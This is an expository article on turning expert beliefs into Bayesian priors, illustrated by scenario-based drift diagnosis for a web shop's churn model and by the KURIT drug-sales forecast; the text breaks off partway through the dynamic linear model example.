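# Stating expert beliefs about how an event changes a feature's distribution as Bayesian priors

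## What the expert is asked to state, and two meanings of spread

Prior elicitation is a structured procedure for turning a person's knowledge about an unknown quantity into a probability distribution. Statisticians call this distribution a *prior* because the person supplies it before seeing the relevant data. The person, called the *expert*, may be a physician, an engineer or a marketing manager and need not know any statistics. A *facilitator* asks the questions, fits a distribution to the answers and shows the expert what it implies. A Bayesian analysis then combines the prior with new observations.

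*Prior Knowledge Elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2024) dates the literature on eliciting priors from a 1967 paper by Winkler, and refers readers to a 2005 survey by Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan and a 2006 textbook by O'Hagan and co-authors. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) sorts the available methods by type, and *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) uses a case study to compare the main protocols. Mikkola and colleagues estimate that only a tiny fraction of the people who fit probabilistic models use dedicated elicitation tools, though programmers keep writing new ones, such as *elicito* (2025) and *bayprior* (2026).

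An expert may be fairly sure that a coming event will shift the average of a measured quantity, or make the cases more alike, but unsure by how much. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024), a paper on machine-learning (ML) models in daily use, gives the example of a web shop that uses age and recent page visits to predict which customers will leave. The shop launches a marketing campaign aimed at young people. Customer age is a *feature*, a measured quantity that varies from case to case. The campaign is a *named event*, a specific occurrence that the expert's estimate is conditional on. If an expert is highly certain that the customers' average age will then be 18, Leest and colleagues would write the belief as a normal distribution with location 18 and spread 1.

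Such a prior is useful because data under the event are scarce or do not exist, and with so few data the prior largely decides the answer. It hardly matters when data are plentiful, as Falconer and colleagues explain. They describe a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. Only a breach would supply data, and the company would probably change the system after a breach, so that one observation would come from conditions that no longer hold. The web shop has a milder version of this problem. Before the campaign, all its records are of customers who came without it, and in the first days afterwards it has only a handful of relevant cases.

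### Customers differ, and the expert may be wrong

The feature's distribution is the share of customers at each age. Two numbers summarise it. The *feature mean* is the average age, and the *feature spread* is the population standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that under the campaign the mean will be 18 years and the spread 5 years.

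A *normal distribution*, the symmetric bell-shaped curve, needs only a mean and a standard deviation. About 68 per cent of it lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. For ages with mean 18 and standard deviation 5, this puts roughly two customers in three between 13 and 23 and about one in forty-four below the age of eight, so the curve describes the ages of a shop's customers only crudely. It describes their average age much better, because averages of reasonably large samples follow the curve closely even when individual values do not.

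Nobody knows the 18 or the 5 in advance. Each is a *parameter*, a fixed number that describes the population under the campaign, and the expert can give each one a prior. Leest and colleagues write this as $\theta = Dist(location, spread)$, where $\theta$ is the parameter, the location is the expert's estimate of it and the spread is the expert's uncertainty about it. This is a second meaning of "spread", so *prior width* is a safer name for the expert's uncertainty. The prior width is the standard deviation of the prior, and the *prior location* is its centre. The first row below uses the numbers from Leest and colleagues, and the second is made up to go with it.

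| Parameter | Prior location | Prior width | The belief in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mean | 18 years | 1 year | "The average will be about 18, and I may be wrong about the average by about 1 year." |
| Feature spread | 5 years | half a year | "Customers will differ by about 5 years, and I may be wrong about that by about half a year." |

(A standard deviation cannot be negative, so a prior for it often has a lopsided shape instead of the normal one.)

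Suppose the feature is customer age, with ages most common near 18 and less common on either side. The feature spread is how widely these ages vary. The expert, who doesn't know the ages, estimates their average and gives a range around it to show how far off the estimate may be. The width of that range is the prior width. Each customer the expert interviews allows a narrower range, but the feature spread stays the same.

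The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) makes the same distinction, using animals as its example. Individuals of a species vary in size, but the mean size of the species is a fixed, unknown number. Statisticians call uncertainty about a randomly chosen individual *aleatory* and uncertainty about the mean *epistemic*. EFSA advises against forcing these labels on experts because the boundary is unclear in practice, but experts do need to know which of the two a question concerns. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) warn that experts may report variation between patients when the facilitator wanted their own uncertainty.

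The distinction also affects what "probability" can mean. Probability is often taught as the share of times an event occurs in a very long run of repetitions, which suits the age of a randomly chosen customer. That definition cannot apply to the average age under one particular campaign, because that average has a single value. EFSA therefore treats probability in elicitation as a degree of belief, measured against a physical standard. A probability of 0.4, for example, means believing something as strongly as one believes that a blind draw from a bag of two red and three white balls will be red. An expert whose prior for the mean has location 18 and width 1 believes with probability 0.68 that the average will fall between 17 and 19.

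Facilitators usually ask for *quantiles*, values below which a stated share of a distribution lies, rather than a standard deviation. In the Sheffield protocol (SHELF), which O'Hagan describes, the expert first gives a plausible range and then a median, a value that the true number is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The expert then splits each half into two equally likely parts, which gives the quartiles. The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.67 standard deviations from its centre, so a median of 18 with quartiles of 17.3 and 18.7 implies a prior width of about 1. A question about the customers themselves would give a much wider interval, because with a feature spread of 5, the middle half of customers fall between 14.6 and 21.4.

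Some analysts start from a likely range instead. The lecture notes *The Normal Model and Jeffreys’ Prior* use a best guess of 25 and a likely range of 10 to 40. They treat the range as covering 95 per cent of the probability, or four standard deviations, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5. If the expert meant a 90 per cent range, the standard deviation would be about 9.1. O'Hagan prefers quartiles partly because he doubts that people can tell a 95 per cent range from a 99 per cent one.

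A facilitator can ask about the parameter or about outcomes that the expert might observe, which the paper on *elicito* calls *structural* and *predictive* elicitation. Bojke and colleagues recommend simple observable quantities for experts without statistical training. That seems sensible, but asking about a single case reveals little about the expert's doubt about a mean. The expert's uncertainty about the age of the next customer combines the variation between customers (a standard deviation of 5 years) with doubt about the average (1 year), so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5^2 + 1^2} \approx 5.1$ years. An expert with no doubt about the average would give 5.0. No facilitator could recover the prior width from so small a difference, so the question has to concern the average of a large group.

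### How data change the prior

*Bayes' rule* gives the effect of new observations. For each possible value of the parameter, one multiplies the prior probability by the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data if that value were the true one, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the *posterior* distribution. For a normal prior on a mean, with the feature spread known, the rule comes down to an addition. Nygren (2026), in *Normal–Normal Conjugacy for One Mean*, derives it in terms of *precision*, which is one divided by the square of a standard deviation:

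$$\frac{1}{\tau_n^2} = \frac{1}{\tau_0^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_n = \frac{\mu_0/\tau_0^2 + n\bar{y}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\tau_0$ are the prior location and width, $\sigma$ is the feature spread, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of $n$ observed cases. The posterior precision is the sum of the prior's precision and the data's precision. The posterior mean $\mu_n$ is the average of the expert's estimate and the observed average, weighted by their precisions. The remaining uncertainty is $\tau_n$.

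Suppose the campaign has begun and the first 25 customers average 20 years, while the expert's prior mean is 18. The prior's precision is $1/1^2 = 1$ and the data's precision is $25/5^2 = 1$, so the two are weighted equally and the posterior mean is 19. The posterior precision is 2, so the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ years. If the observed average stays at 20 as more customers arrive, the calculation continues as follows.

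| Customers observed | Weight on the expert's 18 | Posterior mean | Remaining doubt about the mean | Feature spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.0 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 25 | 50% | 19.0 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 100 | 20% | 19.6 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 400 | 6% | 19.9 | 0.24 | 5 |

The last column is constant because the calculation assumes that the feature spread is known. If it were unknown, data from more customers would make the estimate of it more precise without pulling it towards zero. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* makes the general distinction that research may reduce or increase uncertainty but does not change variability, which consists of real differences. Variability still affects uncertainty about the average, because a more varied population requires a larger sample for the same precision. If the customers had differed by 10 years instead of 5, the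 shop would have needed 100 of them to learn as much about the average as it learned from 25.

The formula also implies that a prior counts for as much as $\sigma^2/\tau_0^2$ observed cases, which is 25 customers in the example. Nygren's illustration has a much weaker prior. A sleep researcher expects students to average 7 hours a night and gives that average a standard deviation of 1.5 hours. The standard deviation among individual students is 1.8 hours, so the prior counts for about one and a half students. After 22 students have averaged 6.1 hours, the posterior mean is 6.16 with a standard deviation of 0.37, and the researcher's original estimate has almost no effect.

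If the marketing expert confuses the two spreads and gives the spread among customers, 5 years, as the prior width, the prior counts for only as much as one customer. After 25 observations the posterior mean is then 19.9 instead of 19, so the expert's knowledge has almost no effect. The opposite mistake is *overprecision*, giving a prior too narrow for the expert's actual accuracy. A width of a quarter of a year would count for as much as 400 customers, and the posterior mean would be only 18.1. Judging which width was right requires a record of many estimates, from which one can assess *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. For well-calibrated normal priors, the truth should lie within one prior width of the location about 68 per cent of the time.

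In the normal update, the posterior standard deviation depends on the number of observations, not on their values. If the first 25 customers had averaged 30 years, the posterior mean would have been 24, again with a standard deviation of 0.71, although neither the expert's prior nor the data supported 24. A sensible analyst would stop and ask whether the expert had misjudged the campaign or had a different campaign in mind.

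### An estimate for one event, and the event's own probability

All these numbers are conditional on the campaign taking place. Suppose that the average age without it would be 34, that the expert could state this too to within about a year, and that the campaign has an even chance of going ahead. If asked only for next quarter's average age, the expert would have to blend the two cases. The blend would be centred at 26, with a standard deviation of about 8 years. The expert expects an average near 26 in neither case, and most of the width comes from doubt about whether the marketing department will run the campaign. Asked a question that begins "if the campaign runs", the expert would again give a location of 18 and a width of 1.

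The condition has to be specific. "Average age" could refer to everyone on the shop's books or only to those who arrive during the campaign, and these averages may differ by many years. EFSA's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* avoids this ambiguity by defining each quantity for a single region, period and scenario, and assessing each alternative separately. O'Hagan took a similar approach in a 2014 workshop he facilitated on how common long-term illnesses would be among older people in Britain in 2035. The experts gave their judgments for "business as now", and a questionnaire a few days later asked about other scenarios. O'Hagan considers it appreciably harder to judge one quantity given a particular value of another than to judge a single quantity, and he knows of essentially no research on which questions of this kind people answer most reliably. Supposing that a campaign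 runs is probably easier, since the expert has to imagine only one change.

The event's probability is a separate judgment, and often a different person is better placed to make it. The marketing director may know whether the budget will pass, while an analyst knows how earlier campaigns changed the customer base. News about the budget should change the event's probability but not the estimate of 18. Leest and colleagues therefore record the two separately, rating the event's likelihood as low, moderate or high. They need both when the shop's data shift for an unknown reason. For each candidate event, they compute the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over the expert's prior, and multiply it by the probability of the event itself. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods, called a *Bayes factor*, measures how strongly the data favour one explanation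 over the other, before accounting for how common each event is.

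## A marketing campaign and a churn model: beliefs used to explain a change in the data

The web shop's model predicts *churn* (customers leaving), and the shop can send a discount to anyone who seems likely to leave. The model learned from past customers how age and recent page visits relate to churn, but the customers change after training. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper with the estimate of 18 years, distinguishes two kinds of change. *Feature drift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$. *Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y|X)$, the probability of the outcome for a customer with given features.

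Suppose that one in ten 20-year-olds with five recent visits has been leaving. If a campaign doubles the number of such customers, the distribution of ages changes, but one in ten of them still leaves and the model's predictions remain right. If a competitor opens a better service and three in ten now leave, concept drift has made the learned rule wrong, and the model underestimates these customers' risk of leaving.

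### Harmless and harmful changes set off the same alarm

The shop could measure the model's accuracy directly if it knew who had left. But it counts a customer as churned only after a set period, such as a month or a year, and a campaign may be over by then. Engineers watch the features instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common tool, compares the share of customers below each age in recent data with the share in the training data and measures the largest gap. A large gap means the age distribution has changed, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

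Leest and colleagues describe two events that would trigger such an alarm. In one, the shop runs its campaign for young people and the average age falls. The new customers are as satisfied as the old ones were, so the model still works. In the other, a competitor advertises a new product line to young people. They then visit the shop less and become more likely to leave, and the model fails.

These two events change different features, so an attentive engineer might tell them apart. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of ML monitoring, gives a harder example, in which a sudden drop in page visits from younger users has three possible causes. The shop may have run a campaign for older shoppers that temporarily skews the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how young people behave,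 in which case the model needs retraining. Or a software change may have corrupted the logs, in which case somebody has to repair the data pipeline.

Concept drift can also occur without triggering an alarm. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), which classifies drift by its cause, points out that a change in the target can reduce accuracy while the distribution of the features stays the same. A method that starts from feature drift will miss this case, no matter what the experts know about it.

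People in the company often know why the features moved, but the alarm usually goes to an on-call engineer who looks after many models built by other teams. Leest and colleagues quote an engineer from an earlier interview study who complained of "alert fatigue" and of lacking the domain expertise to know when to act. They propose collecting that expertise beforehand. Marketing staff, product developers and others describe events that could disturb the model, an engineer records the descriptions in a standard form, and software compares them with the data whenever the features drift.

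### What goes into a scenario record

Each record covers one named event and one model. The table lists the parts of a record, with entries for the youth campaign in the last column. Those entries are made up, except for the age estimate.

| Part of the record | Content | Youth campaign |
|---|---|---|
| ML model | Name and version | Churn model, version 3 |
| Scenario description | The event and its context | Four-week campaign aimed at students, starting in September |
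| Bayesian model | Priors for the affected features | Mean age: normal, location 18, width 1 |
| Scenario understanding | Severity, speed, duration and recurrence of any concept drift, and how likely the event is | No concept drift; moderate likelihood |
| Scenario response | Optional instructions | Leave the model running |

In the notation $\theta = Dist(location, spread)$, the campaign entry is a normal distribution with location 18 and spread 1. The spread describes how uncertain the expert is about the average age, so the expert needs a separate prior for how much customers' ages vary.

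The expert can express the belief with a different distribution, such as a uniform one that treats every average age from 16 to 20 as equally likely and excludes all others. The expert can also give a relative estimate, for example that the average will be 17 years below the one in the training data. This suits someone who knows what campaigns do but not how old the shop's customers are. Estimates can also be restricted to a subgroup. For the competitor's campaign, the expert would naturally estimate the average number of page visits among young customers, because nobody expects older ones to react.

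Some of the numbers can come from old data instead of an interview. Once the labels for a past period have arrived, engineers can look for times when accuracy dropped and check which features drifted then. Leest and colleagues call this retrospective analysis and use it to find problems that recur. It helps little with a kind of event that has never happened before, so the record for such an event depends on the expert.

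The entry on concept drift is also a judgement. The expert claimed in advance that this campaign would do no harm. The software can find that recent ages match the youth campaign, but the engineer can't tell from those ages whether satisfaction has changed. If the expert's claim is wrong, the software may identify the event correctly and still recommend the wrong response.

The right response also depends on how the drift behaves over time. If the change keeps recurring, the shop can reactivate an earlier version of the model. If it is abrupt and lasting, the model may need complete retraining. If it is brief, retraining is a mistake, and a simpler model may be enough until the data return to normal.

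### From the record to a Bayes factor

When the alarm goes off, the software takes a *sliding window* of recent observations, for instance the last 25 customers, and treats each scenario as a hypothesis about them. The probability of scenario $M$ after seeing data $D$ is

$$P(M|D) = \frac{P(M)\,P(D|M)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\,P(D|M_j)}.$$

Leest and colleagues give only the numerator. Without the denominator, the normalising constant, the results do not sum to one and so are not probabilities, although their order and ratios are correct. An engineer can find the best-matching scenario without the constant, but needs it to know whether that scenario has a probability of 40 or 95 per cent.

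$P(M)$ is the event's prior probability. The software converts the expert's ratings of low, moderate or high into numbers that sum to one, but the paper does not specify the values. If low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, three scenarios rated low, moderate and high would get probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A scale like this can make one event at most three times as probable as another, which is far less than the difference between an event that happens weekly and one that happens once in ten years.

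$P(D|M)$ is the marginal likelihood:

$$P(D|M) = \int P(D|\theta, M)\,P(\theta|M)\,d\theta.$$

The integral averages the probability of the observed ages over every possible mean age, weighted by the expert's prior. Suppose the expert considers only three mean ages, 17, 18 and 19, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the 25 customers in the window have an average age of 20. If individual ages have a standard deviation of 5 years, the average of 25 customers has a standard deviation of 1 year around the true mean. The probability densities at 20 under the three means are 0.004, 0.054 and 0.242, and their weighted average is 0.089. About two-thirds of that comes from the value 19, although the expert thought it only half as likely as 18. A scenario therefore gets a good score if the prior gives reasonable weight to values near the truth, even when the prior is centred elsewhere.

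The integral rarely has an exact solution when several parameters are uncertain, and Leest and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. One is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, in which a computer moves randomly through possible parameter values and visits the more probable ones more often. This is slow, and because the visited values describe the posterior, calculating the marginal likelihood from them takes another step. The other is to choose a *conjugate* prior, for which there is a formula for the integral.

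A prior is conjugate to a likelihood if the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. The paper instead explains conjugacy as the observed data and the expert's estimates following "the same distribution", which isn't quite right. That wording may come from the normal case, where the conjugate prior for the mean is also normal if the feature's spread is known. But page visits are counts, so an analyst might model them with a Poisson distribution. The conjugate prior for its mean is a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values rather than only whole numbers.

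The correct definition of a conjugate prior matters because the record allows several priors that are not conjugate. One is a uniform prior for a normal mean. Another is the usual pair of separate priors for a mean and a standard deviation, because the conjugate version requires uncertainty about the mean to grow with the feature's spread. The comparison is still possible with these priors, since a computer can evaluate the integral on a fine grid when there are only one or two parameters. But an engineer who insists on the quick conjugate formula may have to change the beliefs the expert stated.

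The formula handles one feature at a time, and the software then multiplies the results, which assumes that the features are nearly uncorrelated. Correlated features make the evidence look stronger than it is. An extreme case would be a model that uses both visits in the past 14 days and visits in the past 15 days. If each feature alone favours a scenario by a factor of 4, multiplying gives 16, though the second feature adds almost no information. Age and page visits overlap much less, but they are also dependent if young customers browse differently from older ones.

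Finally, the software compares each scenario with a *reference model*, which is built from the training data and represents no change. Leest and colleagues describe comparing posterior probabilities to obtain a Bayes factor, but the ratio of posterior probabilities is the *posterior odds*. This equals the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of marginal likelihoods, if the scenario and the reference model have the same prior probability. The software either shows the engineer a list of scenarios with their Bayes factors or automatically carries out the top scenario's response once that scenario's Bayes factor exceeds a threshold.

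Leest and colleagues tested the identification step on simulated scenarios with a Bayes factor threshold of 5. A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as probable under the scenario as under the reference. If these were the only two possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, the scenario's probability would rise from 50 to 83 per cent. They varied the estimate's error, measured as a proportion of the true parameter value, and its stated uncertainty. Detection was typically most accurate when the error was small and the prior narrow. Estimates with larger errors could still lead to the right scenario if their stated uncertainty was also large.

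The simulation thus supports the arithmetic. It involved no marketing staff or other human experts, so it did not measure how large people's errors are in such a task or whether they choose wide priors when they should. Leest and colleagues leave these questions to future work. They planned workshops and focus groups to find out what experts can describe in enough detail and whether scenarios built from those descriptions are accurate enough. They then planned to use surveys and interviews to learn whether engineers find the method useful.

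### Why the prior width matters

Leest and colleagues report the pattern from their simulation but do not derive it. The derivation below and its numbers are not from their paper. The derivation covers the simplest case, a normal prior for the mean of a feature whose spread $\sigma$ is known.

The expert's prior for the mean has location $m$ and width $s$. The average $\bar{y}$ of $n$ customers differs from the true mean by a sampling error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The expert's error and the sampling error are independent, so their variances add. Before anyone sees the window, its average therefore has the distribution

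$$\bar{y} \sim N\!\left(m,\; s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

Write $V$ for the variance $s^2 + \sigma^2/n$ and $\delta$ for the distance between the observed average and $m$. The density at the observed value is

$$p(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\, e^{-\delta^2/(2V)}.$$

If every hypothesis assumes the same $\sigma$, the ratio of these densities is the Bayes factor for the whole window. The scatter of individual ages around their average contributes the same factor to each hypothesis's likelihood, so it cancels in the ratio.

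A larger $V$ has two effects. The fraction in front gets smaller, since a wide prior distributes its probability over many values. The exponential gets larger, since a given miss is less surprising under a wide prior. To find the best compromise, take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to $V$ to zero:

$$-\frac{1}{2V} + \frac{\delta^2}{2V^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so } V = \delta^2 \text{ and } s = \sqrt{\delta^2 - \sigma^2/n}.$$

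If $\delta^2$ is smaller than $\sigma^2/n$, the best width is zero. In that case sampling error alone is enough to account for the miss.

In the youth campaign example, $m = 18$, $\sigma = 5$ and $n = 25$, so $\sigma^2/n = 1$. If the window averages 20, then $\delta = 2$ and the best width is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ years. The table gives the densities for several widths and three possible observed averages.

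| Prior width | Window averages 19 | Window averages 20 | Window averages 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.104 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.73 | 0.176 | 0.121 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.103 | 0.0051 |

When the expert is wrong by two years, the width hardly matters as long as it isn't close to zero. Widths of 1 and 3 give almost the same density, and the best width is only about 17 per cent better than either. When the expert is wrong by eight years, a width of 3 gives a density about 160,000 times that for a width of 1. Even if the expert is exactly right and the window averages 18, a width of 1 gives a density only a little more than twice that for a width of 3 (0.282 against 0.126). Because being too cautious does far less harm than being too confident, an expert who hesitates between two widths should usually pick the larger.

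Nobody can use this formula to choose $s$ in advance, because $\delta$ is known only once the data have arrived, but we can find the width that does best on average. If the expert's estimate is $e$ years from the true mean, the average of $\delta^2$ over many windows is $e^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Putting this in place of $\delta^2$ gives a best width of $e$. Similarly, if an expert estimates many events with a typical error (the root of the average squared error) of 3 years, the width with the best average log density is 3 years, which is also the calibrated width. Experts who know how wrong they tend to be therefore score better, which explains why Leest and colleagues found that an inaccurate estimate with suitably large uncertainty could still work.

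Collecting more data doesn't repair a prior that is too narrow. A few hundred customers are enough to outweigh the expert's opinion when the shop only wants to estimate the average age, but the marginal likelihood measures how well the expert's prior predicted the data. As more data makes the true average clearer, a poor prediction counts more heavily against the prior. With 2,500 customers averaging 26, the density of that average under a prior with a width of 3 is more than 500 billion times its density under a prior with a width of 1.

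### A weak reference model and rival scenarios

When the window averages 26, the density under the narrow prior is only 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, but the campaign scenario can still pass, depending on the hypothesis it is compared with. Suppose that customers in the training data averaged 35 years and that the engineer fixes the reference mean at that value, with no width. Only sampling error can then account for the nine-year gap between the observed average and the reference, so the density under the reference is about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸. The Bayes factor for the narrow campaign scenario is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁰, far above the threshold of 5, even though the expert was eight years out with a stated doubt of one year. The scenario passes whenever the window averages less than about 27.8 years.

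The software makes this comparison only after it has detected drift, when the reference already fits badly. Any scenario whose mean differs from 35 in the same direction as the new data is likely to fit better. A high Bayes factor against this reference is therefore good evidence that something changed, which the engineer already knew, but poor evidence that the named event caused the change.

A scenario can even pass when the feature moves the other way. With a width of 3, the youth campaign exceeds the threshold once the average rises above about 43 years, and at 44 its Bayes factor is about 260. An average of 44 is very improbable for a campaign aimed at students, but it is even more improbable under a reference that allows only for sampling error, because far enough from both centres the wider of two normal distributions always has the higher density. The reference should therefore have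 a width that reflects how much the average normally moves from one window to the next. If that is 1 year, the average has to rise above about 49 before the campaign scenario passes.

*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) found a related weakness in control charts for the time between failures. Its method detected changes and recoveries faster on average than a classical chart, but performed worst when the process changed in the opposite direction to the one in the prior. It recommends such a prior mainly when the prior represents the changes the user wants to detect. It also sets its alarm threshold by simulating data under normal conditions, allowing for uncertainty about what is normal. The web shop could set its threshold this way instead of using 5, although a better threshold would still not show the engineer which event had occurred.

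Identifying the event requires comparing the scenarios with each other. Suppose a second record describes a free-delivery offer that the expert expects to bring the average age to 33 years, with a width of 2, and the average age in the window is again 26.

| Hypothesis | Prior location | Prior width | Density at 26 | Bayes factor against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 35 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |
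| Youth campaign, narrow prior | 18 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Youth campaign, wide prior | 18 | 3 | 0.0051 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Free-delivery offer | 33 | 2 | 0.0013 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

All the scenarios pass the threshold, but the choice between them depends on the width of the prior. The youth campaign beats the free-delivery offer by a factor of nearly 4 with the wide prior, but loses by a factor of about 42,000 with the narrow one. No rating of low, moderate or high could offset that second difference. If the youth campaign was the true cause, the expert's overprecision has made the software choose the wrong event.

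The engineer should also read the winning margin with care, because the calculation includes only two events. Given equal prior probabilities, the youth campaign with the wide prior has a probability of 79 per cent and the free-delivery offer 21 per cent. A broken age field in the registration form has a probability of zero if nobody wrote a record for it. A very wide prior can also mislead, because with a width of 20 years the youth campaign would get a fair score for almost any change in age, including many that other events had caused.

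The width cannot help when an expert expects two events to have the same effect on every recorded feature. The events' marginal likelihoods are then equal, and only the ratings of the events themselves can separate them. In the example of the falling page visits, an expert could do better by describing more than young people's visits. A campaign for older shoppers should also raise the share of older visitors, and a fault in the logs should reduce the recorded visits of every age group.

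An estimate of the feature's spread can help for the same reason. If the window average is 26, a likely cause is that about 53 per cent of the customers in the window are newcomers averaging 18 years old and the rest are regulars averaging 35. The expert's estimate of 18 would then be correct for the newcomers but not for the window as a whole. With a spread of 5 years within each group, the ages in the whole window would have a standard deviation of nearly 10 years. An engineer who looked only at the average would miss this, and the calculation above would no longer apply because it assumes a spread of 5 throughout. This is another reason to record whose average the expert is estimating.

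### How working teams use knowledge about events

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners what information they use when a model's data change. They held seven focus groups, each lasting about an hour, with 37 participants from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The participants placed their own system on a printed poster, then described how problems were discovered in real incidents and how they had found the causes.

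Detecting a change was usually easier than knowing when it mattered. As one participant put it, the metrics "naturally go up or down". In two sessions, participants described asking business analysts, who follow the data live and hear about campaigns and supply problems, but this requires another conversation for each alarm. Participants in two sessions also said they had no way to track outside events as they happened. None of the 37 participants used probabilistic scenarios in production, whether from *Expert Monitoring* or similar research.

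One team's experience suggests that recording basic facts about an event may be useful even where experts cannot supply good priors. The team retrained its model on data affected by a temporary event, and the model adapted to the new pattern. When the pattern disappeared, performance fell. With a record of the event's likely duration, the team might have known not to retrain, even without a precise estimate of any mean.

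Some teams already write down simpler beliefs about their data. In two sessions participants described fixed rules, for example that a user's age must lie between 18 and 100, or that the model should classify between 4 and 6 per cent of cases as positive. Such a rule catches gross errors, but it doesn't distinguish more plausible values within the range from less plausible ones, and it doesn't change when a campaign starts. Teams in four sessions tracked their metrics separately for subgroups such as countries, device types or very active users. In one incident every subgroup shifted, though in different ways. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in a system the model depended on.

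The scenarios should include internal faults as well as market events. Otherwise, the software will tend to attribute broken data to the market event with the most similar effect. Participants in six of the seven sessions reported problems with data integrity, the most common kind of failure. A data engineer might be able to estimate how a failed processing job changes the average age, but a marketing expert cannot.

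The focus groups are weaker evidence about the experts themselves. Seventeen participants were data scientists, fifteen were ML engineers, three were platform engineers and only two were business stakeholders. The study therefore describes how technical staff obtain knowledge about events, but provides little evidence on whether the people who have that knowledge could express it as a location and a width. Leest and colleagues also relied on participants' accounts and did not inspect dashboards or incident records.

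Numerical priors are rare in research as well. Of the 94 studies in the 2025 survey, Leest and colleagues counted 21 that describe the expected effects of events and 15 that represent any kind of background knowledge with probability distributions. They cite only six that also use Bayesian priors to express uncertainty about the parameters. Six studies describe events in words, for engineers to consult when they diagnose a failure later, and one of these also uses Bayesian priors. The survey covers peer-reviewed work up to 2024, so it would miss later attempts.

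No later test of *Expert Monitoring* with human experts seems to exist. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's publication list for Joran Leest, the lead author, contained none in May 2026, and his two papers at the software conference CAIN 2026 concern causal maps and observability in practice. Limited evaluation is common in the field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a different set of 94 sources, more than half from outside the academic literature. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and nine had been evaluated in live production.

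In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, the same research group (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a method in which experts draw a diagram of which quantities influence which. The example is again a churn model. Suppose the shop's customers have become younger and less active. If customers of any given age are as active as before, the change in ages explains the change in activity. If activity has changed within each age group, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a competitor's offer or a fault in the logs. The analysis estimates these relationships from data before and after the change, so experts don't have to predict how young the customers will become. However, the method needs detailed records from every part of the system, and it can trace a change to an outside event only if the diagram includes that event. Leest and colleagues have not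 yet tested the method, and list experiments on simulated systems and case studies in companies as the next steps.

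## A rival drug leaves the market: a forecast revised by judgement

The web shop's software uses an expert's prior to explain a past change, but forecasters also use this kind of prior before a change, when a company must decide how much to produce without sales figures from the new conditions. *Subjective intervention in formal models* (1989) argues that forecasting models succeed only if their users can intervene when they learn of an event the equations do not cover.

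West and Harrison (1997), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, illustrate this with a drug called KURIT. The lecture slides *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* give the calculation, and *Example First order DLM* retells the background. KURIT sold about 100 units a month until its maker introduced a new formulation. The company's market experts thought demand had most likely grown to 130 units. They considered it unlikely to have fallen by more than 10 units or risen by more than 70. The company treated this 80-unit range as four standard deviations, which gives a prior with location 130 and width 20. (The slides attribute the expected rise to an advertising campaign, but the numbers are the same.)

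### A level that moves from month to month

A *dynamic linear model* explains a series of observations by a quantity that nobody observes directly. For KURIT this is the *level*, the average monthly sales that current demand would produce. The model has two equations:

$$Y_t = \mu_t + \nu_t, \quad \nu_t \sim N(0, 100); \qquad\qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \omega_t, \quad \omega_t \sim N(0, 5).$$

The second number in each bracket is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. The first equation describes sales in month $t$ as the level $\mu_t$ plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 10 units. In the second, the level drifts by about 2.2 units a month. In the terms used for the web shop, the level is a feature mean that can move, and the scatter is the feature spread.

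Suppose that last month's figures left the forecaster with an estimate $m_{t-1}$ of the level and a variance $C_{t-1}$ for the doubt about it. The level may have drifted since, so the variance rises to $R_t = C_{t-1} + 5$. When the new sales figure arrives, the forecaster moves the estimate by a fraction $A_t$ of the forecast error:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + A_t\,(Y_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad A_t = \frac{R_t}{R_t + 100}, \qquad C_t = 100\,A_t.$$

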